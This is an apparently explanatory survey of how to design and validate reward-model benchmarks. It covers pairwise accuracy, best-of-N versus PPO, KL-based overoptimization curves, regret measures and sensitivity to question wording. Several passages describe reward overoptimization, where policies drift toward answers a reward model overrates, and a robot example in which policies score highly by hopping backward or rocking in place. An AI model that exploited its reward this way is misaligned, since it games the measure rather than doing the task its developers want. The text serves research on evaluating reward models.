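# Design criteria for reward-model benchmarks

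## What a reward-model benchmark measures, and five criteria for judging one

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number called the reward. The reward stands in for a person's opinion of the answer or a check that the answer is correct, which can be slow or expensive to get. The policy is the language model whose answers the reward model scores. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers already labeled as better or worse, or as correct or incorrect. It measures how often the rewards agree with those labels.

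Most reward models learn from pairs of answers. A person, or another language model, looks at two answers to one question and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The usual formula comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns two rewards into the probability that answer $y_1$ to question $x$ is better than answer $y_2$:

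$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change it. A reward of 4.5 therefore means little on its own, and benchmarks compare the rewards of answers to the same question.

### Selection and training

Best-of-N selection is the simpler use of a reward model. The policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy stays the same.

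Small errors in the scores can sharply reduce the accuracy of best-of-n selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on 512 grade-school mathematics questions with 32 sampled answers each. With a perfect verifier (a scorer that labels each answer correct or incorrect), best-of-32 got 77.2% of the questions right, which is every question with at least one correct answer among the 32. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut that to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. The drop is steep because the policy was right only about 21% of the time without selection. On average, about 25 of the 32 answers were wrong, so a 10% error rate marks two or three of them as correct.

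Reinforcement learning uses the same scores to change the policy. The policy answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new policy. Benchmark studies usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, credits a 2020 study of summarization with making PPO popular for text, and points out that the follow-up work on InstructGPT in 2022 included no evaluation of its reward model. Training also tests a reward model more severely than selection does, because the policy can drift toward answers the reward model overrates, until higher rewards go with worse answers (overoptimization).

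### Outcome, process and generative reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model scores each step, which helps when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, but step labels cost more to collect. A generative reward model is a language model used as a judge. It writes a verdict or critique, or its probability for a word such as "yes" is used as the score.

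These kinds of reward model overlap. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, February 2026) separates what receives a score (the solution or the step) from how the model produces the score (as a number from an added output layer, or as text). A generative model, which produces text, can therefore also be a process reward model, which scores steps, so a benchmark has to specify which outputs it accepts.

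### Why learned rewards still matter in 2026

Many reasoning tasks no longer need a learned reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which every training question had a programmatic correctness check. Its developers trained no reward model because the noise from one could have swamped the training signal. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that training can rely on true answers in mathematics and code, but still depends on learned rewards for general tasks.

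That division does not fully hold for mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares two automatic checkers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, when each does so independently with probability 1/5. The answer is 448/15625, but the checker rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. A language model used as a judge did worse, rejecting 81 correct answers and accepting 168 incorrect ones.

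*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger. Learned checkers were more accurate on fixed test sets, but policies exploited them more easily in training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong learned verifier matters most when answers are hard to check by rule. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), developers kept rules for code and logic and used learned verifiers for science and mathematics, where the average improvement over a standard rule-based checker was only 2.0%.

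Written proofs have no final answer to match. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two language-model verifiers are favourable. An independent jury gave 23 of 25 such proofs the olympiad's full mark of 7. *ProofVerifier* (2026) tests how well a learned verifier selects among 48 candidate proofs for each of 18 competition problems. A rule-based checker needs a known answer or a set of unit tests, and a new question from a user often comes with neither. Best-of-N must then rely on a learned score or a vote among the answers.

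### One item, one formula and a worked example

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, print a sample item that shows what a benchmark contains. In shortened form, with one of its three rejected answers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. What kind of triangle is it? |
| Chosen answer | All three angles are under 90° and no two are equal, so it is acute and scalene. |
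| Rejected answer | The 80° angle is greater than 90°, so it is obtuse. |

The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, define it by a formula that amounts to

$$\text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, and $w_i$ is 1 if $r(x_i, c_i) > r(x_i, d_i)$ and 0 if not. Here $x_i$ is the question in item $i$, $c_i$ its chosen answer and $d_i$ its rejected one. Under this formula a tie is a loss. A win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points, and random scores give 50%.

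Comparing a correct answer with only one rejected answer is a weak test of a reward model. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim et al., 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones for each problem. The example below shows the treasure problem in this format. The wrong solutions and all the rewards are invented.

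| Solution | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ | 448/15625 | 2.1 |
| Finds the chance of at least four, not exactly four | 521/15625 | 2.4 |
| Takes the number of ways to pick four islands as 21, not 35 | 1344/78125 | 1.8 |
| Squares 4/5 instead of cubing it | 112/3125 | 1.7 |
| Leaves out the factor 35 | 64/78125 | 1.2 |
| Ignores the three islands without treasure | 7/125 | 1.0 |
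| Swaps the two exponents | 1792/15625 | 0.9 |
| Counts the islands in order, 840 ways | 10752/15625 | 0.4 |
| Adds 1/5 four times | 4/5 | −1.3 |
| Divides four by seven | 4/7 | −1.6 |

This reward model scores the correct solution above eight of the nine wrong ones, an accuracy of 89%. Best-of-10 over the same solutions still returns a wrong answer, 521/15625, because the model scores that solution highest. A benchmark that compared the correct solution only with the solution that answered 4/7 would have recorded a perfect result.

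### RewardBench and its successors

The pairwise design became standard with *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its core set contains 2,985 pairs in four sections.

| Section | Pairs | What separates chosen from rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A clearly stronger answer against a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Close calls and trick cases, such as a good-looking answer to a slightly different question |
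| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful reply, or a helpful reply against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against buggy code (984), or a reference solution against a faulty model solution (447) |

Lambert and colleagues computed accuracy for each section, giving mathematics and code equal weight within Reasoning, and then averaged the section scores. They gave half weight to a fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, because its labels were noisy and its tasks poorly defined.

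The best open model in their 2024 table scored 89.0 overall and 97.3 on Reasoning. Those scores are now out of date, and the Reasoning score probably overstated the model's ability even then. *AceMath* (2024) notes that people wrote the correct mathematics solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model could therefore pick the correct solution in many of those pairs on style alone. By March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) described scores on RewardBench as close to saturation, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November, still uses it alongside RM-Bench. That paper swaps the sizes of the Safety and Reasoning sections, so the counts above are the ones to use.

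RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, is the direct successor to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues gathered 1,865 questions, most of them unpublished and from real users. In five of the six domains, they paired each correct answer with three incorrect ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best average in the paper's table is 84.1.

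In September 2026, Wang and colleagues evaluated their reward model on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks they call standard: RM-Bench, PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. PPE is meant to produce scores that predict the results of training, RMB includes best-of-N tests, and JudgeBench mainly tests objective correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer variants for long documents and for individual users' preferences.

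Gehrmann doubts that general-purpose benchmarks of this kind are very useful, because a reward model for training has to reflect an organization's own policies, such as which requests to refuse. Two organizations' reward models may therefore not be comparable at all. This objection is strong for the Safety section above but much weaker for the treasure problem, where 448/15625 is correct whoever trains the model.

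### The five criteria

Pan and colleagues give five criteria for a benchmark of reward models for reasoning:

1. Coverage: the benchmark should span many kinds of task and levels of difficulty, with several candidate answers per question and varied wrong answers, ideally from different language models.
2. Bias control: the way the benchmark collects and combines scores should not favour some answers for reasons unrelated to their quality.
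3. Sensitivity: a small change in wording that makes an answer wrong should produce a clear change in the reward.
4. Scalability: automated labelling or scoring should make it practical to evaluate reward models on large datasets.
5. Policy correlation: reward models that score higher on the benchmark should also yield better policies.

Three of these criteria date from October 2024, when Liu and colleagues set out the principles behind RM-Bench: sensitivity to subtle changes, robustness against style biases, and correlation with policy models. The survey keeps sensitivity and policy correlation almost unchanged, citing RM-Bench, but its bias criterion covers different problems. Liu and colleagues meant that a wrong answer should not win because it is longer or better formatted. The survey's examples are distortions from combining step scores and a judge's preference for an answer because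 of its position in a pair or because the judge's own model wrote it. Anyone building a benchmark has to deal with both sets of problems.

Pan and colleagues support the five criteria with citations. They do not grade existing benchmarks against the criteria or test by experiment whether a benchmark that meets them leads to better choices of reward model. Evidence on both points must come from other studies, chiefly those that built benchmarks and then used the reward models they had ranked for training or selection.

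## Deciding what the benchmark score should predict

Developers use a benchmark score to predict which reward model will give them the best policy or the best selected answers, usually before they train a policy. The designer first has to decide which of these outcomes the score should predict, because best-of-N selection and PPO training depend on different properties of the rewards.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Suppose one reward model gives three answers rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 3, 2.9 and −5. Best-of-3 returns the same answer with either model, but PPO would behave differently, because the gaps between rewards determine how strongly each update pushes the policy toward or away from an answer. The second model would mostly train the policy to avoid the third answer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through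 the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that best-of-N favours reward models that rank precisely, while PPO needs a stable learning signal more than an exact ranking.

Their results on MATH500 show that a reward model that does better in best-of-n sampling can do no better in PPO training. With one 7-billion-parameter policy, best-of-64 reached 56.2% accuracy using the process reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and 46.0% using internlm2-7b-reward. After PPO, accuracy was 29.4% with either reward model. Across the ten reward models tried both ways, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64 but only from 26.0% to 30.2% under PPO. Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 percentage points, so some of the PPO differences amount to only a few problems, and no benchmark could predict them reliably.

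PPO is also sensitive to the match between reward model and policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models could do well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N but still lag in PPO if they were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Optimization strength as KL divergence

Best-of-4 and best-of-1,024 put very different pressure on a reward model. Researchers measure that pressure by how far selection or training moves the policy from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

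$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the old one rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone, but it changes which answers come out, so it has a KL divergence too. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. Putting that density into the definition gives

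$$KL_{bon} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.93 for n = 1,024. At large n, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.69 nats.

The formula assumes that the policy almost never produces the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. For a policy with only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which for n = 1,024 means a probability well under one in a million. Full written solutions to hard problems will usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

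### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes as a policy is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" reward model, as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

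The true reward first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, and the starting policy's reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{bon} - \beta_{bon}\,d) \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL}\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had smaller β, so their curves bent down later.

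The two formulas do not share a scale. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because each update starts from an already altered policy, and some of the change in the policy is unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A benchmark designer can use it to compare best-of-16 with best-of-256, but not best-of-256 with a PPO run.

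They attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the reward model differed from the true reward only by random, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would pick up more noise, but the true reward would keep rising. A model might instead learn that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but fails for very long ones. Such errors are hard to catch with a benchmark made only of ordinary answers.

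How soon the fall comes also depends on the training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and n up to 8,192. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$, where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For their smallest reward model, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely (R² of 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990).

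Under this bound, doubling the number of training comparisons supports about 0.69 more nats, the same amount that doubling n uses. Reward models trained on different amounts of data should therefore peak at different values of n. A test at one fixed n may measure some models before their peak and others after it.

### The degree of overoptimization

A whole curve is awkward to compare with a benchmark score, so Kim and colleagues reduced it to one number, the degree of overoptimization, γ. They sampled 1,024 answers to each MATH500 problem and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula twice. The curve $f$ gives the true reward when the true reward itself does the selecting, and $g$ gives the true reward when the reward model selects. Then

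$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the strongest selection tested. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the true reward does. A γ of 1 typically means that its selections are no better on average than random answers.

As an invented example, let $f(x) = x(30 - 5x)$ and $g(x) = x(20 - 6x)$, where $x = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$ and gains are measured in percentage points of accuracy over a single random answer.

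| N | √KL | Gain when the true reward selects | Gain when the reward model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 21 | 12 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 35 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 43 | 13 |

Up to x = 2.44, the area between the curves is 34.5 and the area under $f$ is 64.9, so γ, their ratio, is 0.53. The paper defines x as the square root of the KL divergence in its main text and as the divergence itself in an appendix. The two definitions give different areas, so anyone reproducing γ has to choose one.

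Kim and colleagues computed γ with two versions of the true reward: whether the final answer is correct, and the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which had the best results in best-of-64. With correctness as the true reward and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, γ ranged from 0.416 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM to 0.994 for a small general-purpose reward model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the lowest γ, 0.349, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM had the second lowest, 0.435. γ therefore depends on the policy and the set of questions as well as the reward model.

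The name is somewhat misleading, because γ counts any shortfall from the ideal curve, not just a decline. In the example above, a reward model whose gain rose in a straight line to 25 points at N = 1,024 would also have a γ of 0.53. A developer planning to use best-of-1,024 would much prefer this model to the one that peaked at 17 points and fell back to 13. γ is also not neutral between the two uses of a reward model, because it is calculated only from best-of-N data.

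The main drawback of γ is the amount of computation needed to measure it. Each reward model has to score 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, or more than 500,000 answers in total. A benchmark with one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each of the same problems requires scoring only 5,000. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a benchmark that takes less computation and whose scores track γ. They advise using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal of its design.

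### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Another yardstick is the true reward that a developer gives up by optimizing against an imperfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, call this loss policy regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's answers. Among all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting one, let $J_{max}$ and $J_{min}$ be the highest and lowest averages. Then

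$$\text{Regret} = \frac{J_{max} - J(\pi)}{J_{max} - J_{min}}$$

Zero is the best value and 1 the worst. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require finding the best and worst possible policies. Wen and colleagues substitute the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the true reward with identical settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, $\pi^*$ reaches 3.0 and $\pi$ reaches 2.2, the ratio is 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.6, which means the reward model delivered 60% of the available gain. Despite the word "drop", higher is better. A ratio of 1 means $\pi$ gained as much as $\pi^*$, and a negative ratio means optimization made the policy worse. Because the ratio describes one setting, such as best-of-64, while γ averages over a range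 of strengths, the ratio suits a developer who already knows which setting they will use.

To test whether accuracy predicts this ratio, Wen and colleagues needed many pairs of a true reward and an imperfect one. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as the imperfect ones, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized policies on the 2,733 distinct questions in RewardBench, using PPO and best-of-1,280. Best-of-1,280 alone required scoring about 35 million answers.

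The design gets 90 pairs from ten models, but it is artificial in two ways. Random label flips produce random errors, while real reward models also make systematic ones, such as favoring long answers. And in half of the pairs, the model used as ground truth was trained on noisier labels than the model being tested. Math problems with known answers don't need a model as ground truth.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if random noise were a reward model's only fault. If the noise is as large as the spread of true rewards, pairwise accuracy is 75%, and only half of any gain in the model's score is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. Under this assumption, a developer would need to know only the accuracy. But in their experiments, reward models with similar accuracy differed in how far the true reward fell, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that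 noise is not the main cause of the fall.

### Measuring the agreement

Once each reward model has a benchmark score and a result from one of these yardsticks, the designer has to measure how well the two agree. The studies mostly use three statistics:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it reflects only whether the two measures put the reward models in the same order.
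- r² is the square of the Pearson correlation, and gives the share of the variation in results that a straight line through the benchmark scores accounts for.

An r² of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.84 or −0.84. Squaring removes the sign, so a benchmark that ranked reward models backwards could still have a high r². The sign therefore needs to be reported as well.

All three statistics include every reward model, even weak ones that nobody would choose. Wen and colleagues add the mean reciprocal rank, which scores only the reward model with the highest accuracy. The score is 1 if that model yields the best policy, 1/2 if it yields the second best, and so on. These scores are then averaged over the choices of true reward.

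### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that compares a reward model with the true reward without optimizing any policy. It first removes differences between the two reward functions that don't change which policy is best, such as a constant added to every reward. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ of what remains over a broad sample of situations and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, under the true reward, of a policy that is optimal for the reward model. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that later distances, known as STARC, also give a lower bound on worst-case regret.

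*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such distances as particularly suitable for data sets that contain true rewards. Language-model benchmarks seldom include these rewards. They record which of two answers a person preferred, not how good each one was, so Wen and colleagues set the distances aside. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where a correct answer can count as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. But EPIC's guarantee also requires the sample to cover whatever the optimized policies will do, and a fixed set of answers may well miss unusual answers that a policy learns to give during training.

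*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) evaluates reward functions that language models wrote for simulated robots, in environments that each come with a reference reward, treated as the true one. In tests with humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much on walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place. A small distance from such a reference would therefore not show that a reward function is good. EPIC's bound also applies only to optimal policies, and real training often ends with a policy that is far from optimal. Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from, for instance if it signals success only at the end of a task.

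## Choosing the questions and varying how they are worded

A reward model can rank chat answers well and mathematics solutions badly, so the questions in a benchmark limit what its score can predict. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing accuracy in each RewardBench category with the normalised drop ratio in each category. The table gives the Spearman correlations with results on mathematics questions.

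| Accuracy measured on | Best-of-N results on mathematics | PPO results on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.610 | 0.145 |
| Chat Hard | 0.343 | 0.275 |
| Chat | 0.288 | 0.185 |
| Safety | 0.282 | 0.313 |
| Code | 0.244 | 0.238 |

Under best-of-N, mathematics accuracy predicts mathematics results far better than accuracy in any other category. Code accuracy predicts them less well than chat accuracy does, even though code might seem the more natural substitute. Code accuracy is also the best predictor of code results (0.717). Categories match less closely outside reasoning. Accuracy on Chat Hard predicts results on Chat questions better (0.682) than accuracy on Chat does (0.529).

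Under PPO, mathematics accuracy is the worst of the five predictors of mathematics results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of question influence each other during training. Best-of-N treats each question separately, but PPO trains one policy on all of them, so a reward model's faults on chat can change how the policy does mathematics. This can't be the whole explanation, since code accuracy still has a correlation of 0.527 with code results under PPO. The experiments also used another reward model's score as the true reward, and results might differ if correctness were the standard.

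### Domains

The ten reward models in that experiment differed only in how many training labels were wrong, but reward models trained on different data can have quite different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model on two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu data scored 74.3 on Factuality, which tests whether a reward model notices false statements, and 71.3 on Focus, which tests whether it notices answers that stray from the question. The best one trained on Skywork data scored 62.9 and 93.7. On mathematics the two models were almost level, at 62.3 and 60.7. Which of them ranked higher on a benchmark would therefore depend on whether it used only Factuality questions or only Focus questions.

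The model with the best average over many domains may not be the best in the domain a developer needs, so the score for that domain is a better basis for choosing. In the RewardBench 2 paper's table of leading models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, 84.1, but scored 77.6 on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5 but scored 89.8 on mathematics.

A benchmark needs enough questions in each domain to distinguish between reward models there. RewardBench 2 has 183 mathematics questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, and a three-point gap between two reward models could easily be due to chance. A benchmark for a mathematics policy should have mostly mathematics questions, even if that leaves room for only a few other domains.

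### Difficulty

A question helps to compare reward models in best-of-N only if the policy gets it right some of the time. If all N answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward model produces the same result. When each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of a mixed set is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With 16 answers, this is almost 1 at p = 0.5, but falls to 0.56 at p = 0.95 and 0.15 at p = 0.99. It also falls as p approaches 0, reaching 0.15 at p = 0.01.

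The right difficulty therefore depends on the policy. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran best-of-N with a weak policy and a strong one. Their question sets included GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems).

| Policy and selection | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, one answer | 54.0 | 7.7 |
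| Llama-3.2 1B, best-of-8 | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, one answer | 95.7 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best-of-16 | 97.1 | 47.0 |

Selection with a reward model raised the weak policy's GSM8K score by 20.7 points and the strong policy's by 1.4. Even a perfect reward model could have raised the strong policy's score by no more than 4.3 points, which makes it hard to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one. The competition problems left the strong policy more room to improve. Since policies keep improving, a benchmark needs questions that are too hard for today's policy, and it should report accuracy by level of difficulty as well as overall.

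Hard questions tend to drop out while a benchmark is being built. For the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of eight models and needed one correct and three incorrect answers per question, so they could not use questions that every model solved or that none did. In Factuality, they dropped about 30% of the items, probably including many of the hardest, because two judge models disagreed about which answer was accurate. A person could write the correct solution to a problem that no model solves, but that would bring back the difference in style that made the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench too easy.

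### Wording

Pan and colleagues include varied phrasing in their coverage criterion and support it with two studies. Both studies tested models that solve problems rather than reward models, so they show a weakness that reward models might share.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*. An invented example is "{name} packs {x} pencils into boxes of {y}. How many boxes does {name} fill?", with the condition that y divides x. They generated 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions, and reviewed ten versions of every template by hand. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

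The gap between the highest and lowest set scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps this large, without any special sensitivity to particular names or numbers. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

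Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since the models may have seen the original questions in training. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. These are 2024 models, and the strongest policies now have little trouble with grade-school arithmetic, but the method still works for harder questions.

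The second study, *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), deliberately changed the conditions of its problems so that the correct answers changed too. Pan and colleagues' survey takes an example from this study, in which replacing "travel" with "drifting" changes a model's accuracy, but presents it as a small variation in wording. Changing one verb can change the answer considerably. In an invented problem, a boat that makes 20 km/h in still water, on a current of 5 km/h, takes 4 hours to travel 100 km downstream but 20 hours to drift the same distance.

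Yan and colleagues built 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, each with an original and a modified version. One original problem asks when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the modified version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5 on the original problems and 22.7 on the modified ones, and the average drop was 52 points. Telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be taken literally only reduced the drop to 47 points. The gap is somewhat inflated because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve. The models date from early 2025 or before.

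A harmless change of wording should not change the ranking of the answers, while a change like Yan and colleagues' should reverse it. A benchmark needs separate tests for the two, because mixing them up would penalize reward models for ranking answers correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) addresses this by checking every variation before testing any model on it. One language model rewrites each question, and a second rejects versions whose answer may have changed. An average of 20.2 variations per question remained, with a range of 3 to 92. That study, too, tests problem-solving models, not reward models.

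Reward models may share these weaknesses, since most start out as ordinary language models. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the choice of starting model largely determined a reward model's mathematics score. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6, while one ten times larger built on Llama 3.1 scored 69.9.

Wen and colleagues tested how rewording questions affects a reward-model benchmark. They had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the benchmark's questions, or replace them with new ones in the same category, and checked how well accuracy still predicted policy results on the original questions. Paraphrasing made little difference under best-of-N, but under PPO the Spearman correlation weakened steadily as the share of paraphrased questions rose.

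The experiment is flawed because its paraphrasing instructions also required GPT-4o to turn any safety-related question into a new, safe one, which would often change the meaning. Safety makes up about a quarter of RewardBench, so some of the decline under PPO may not be due to wording. Until someone repeats the test without that instruction, a designer who wants to predict PPO results should keep the benchmark's questions close in style to those used in training.

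### Removing or swapping the question

Xu and colleagues tested whether reward models use the question at all. They sampled solutions to four sets of mathematics problems and had reward models select among them when given the right question, no question, or a question that belonged to other solutions. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets, using best-of-16 for the Skywork models and best-of-8 for the Llama models.

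| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

(For the 7B Skywork model with the wrong question, the paper prints an average of 64.7, but its four scores average 64.5.)

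Removing the question reduced the gain from selection by less than half a point for the Skywork models and by 3.0 points for the Llama outcome model, more than a quarter of its 10.4-point gain. Using a wrong question reduced it far more, eliminating nearly all of the 7B Skywork model's gain and making selection with either Llama model slightly worse than no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent, with little regard for the problem. That may be too harsh, because a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a reward model can often infer the question from it. A good reward model's gain should also drop when the question is swapped, since none of the solutions answers the new question and the model should not favor any of them. By that standard, the 1.5B Skywork model did worst because it kept about half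 of its gain when it should have kept none, though that half is only one point.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each question with random ones. This changed the 1.5B Skywork model's rewards more than removing the question or swapping in another, especially on GSM8K. They measured only the size of the change, so the result doesn't show whether rewards fell, as they should have. But it suggests that the model compares the numbers in the solution with those in the question.

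A benchmark can test use of the question more sharply by combining the swap with Yan and colleagues' method. Each item has two questions that differ by a phrase, and a correct answer to each. Both answers are scored under both questions, so each serves once as the chosen answer and once as the rejected one. Here are the two cars again, with invented rewards:

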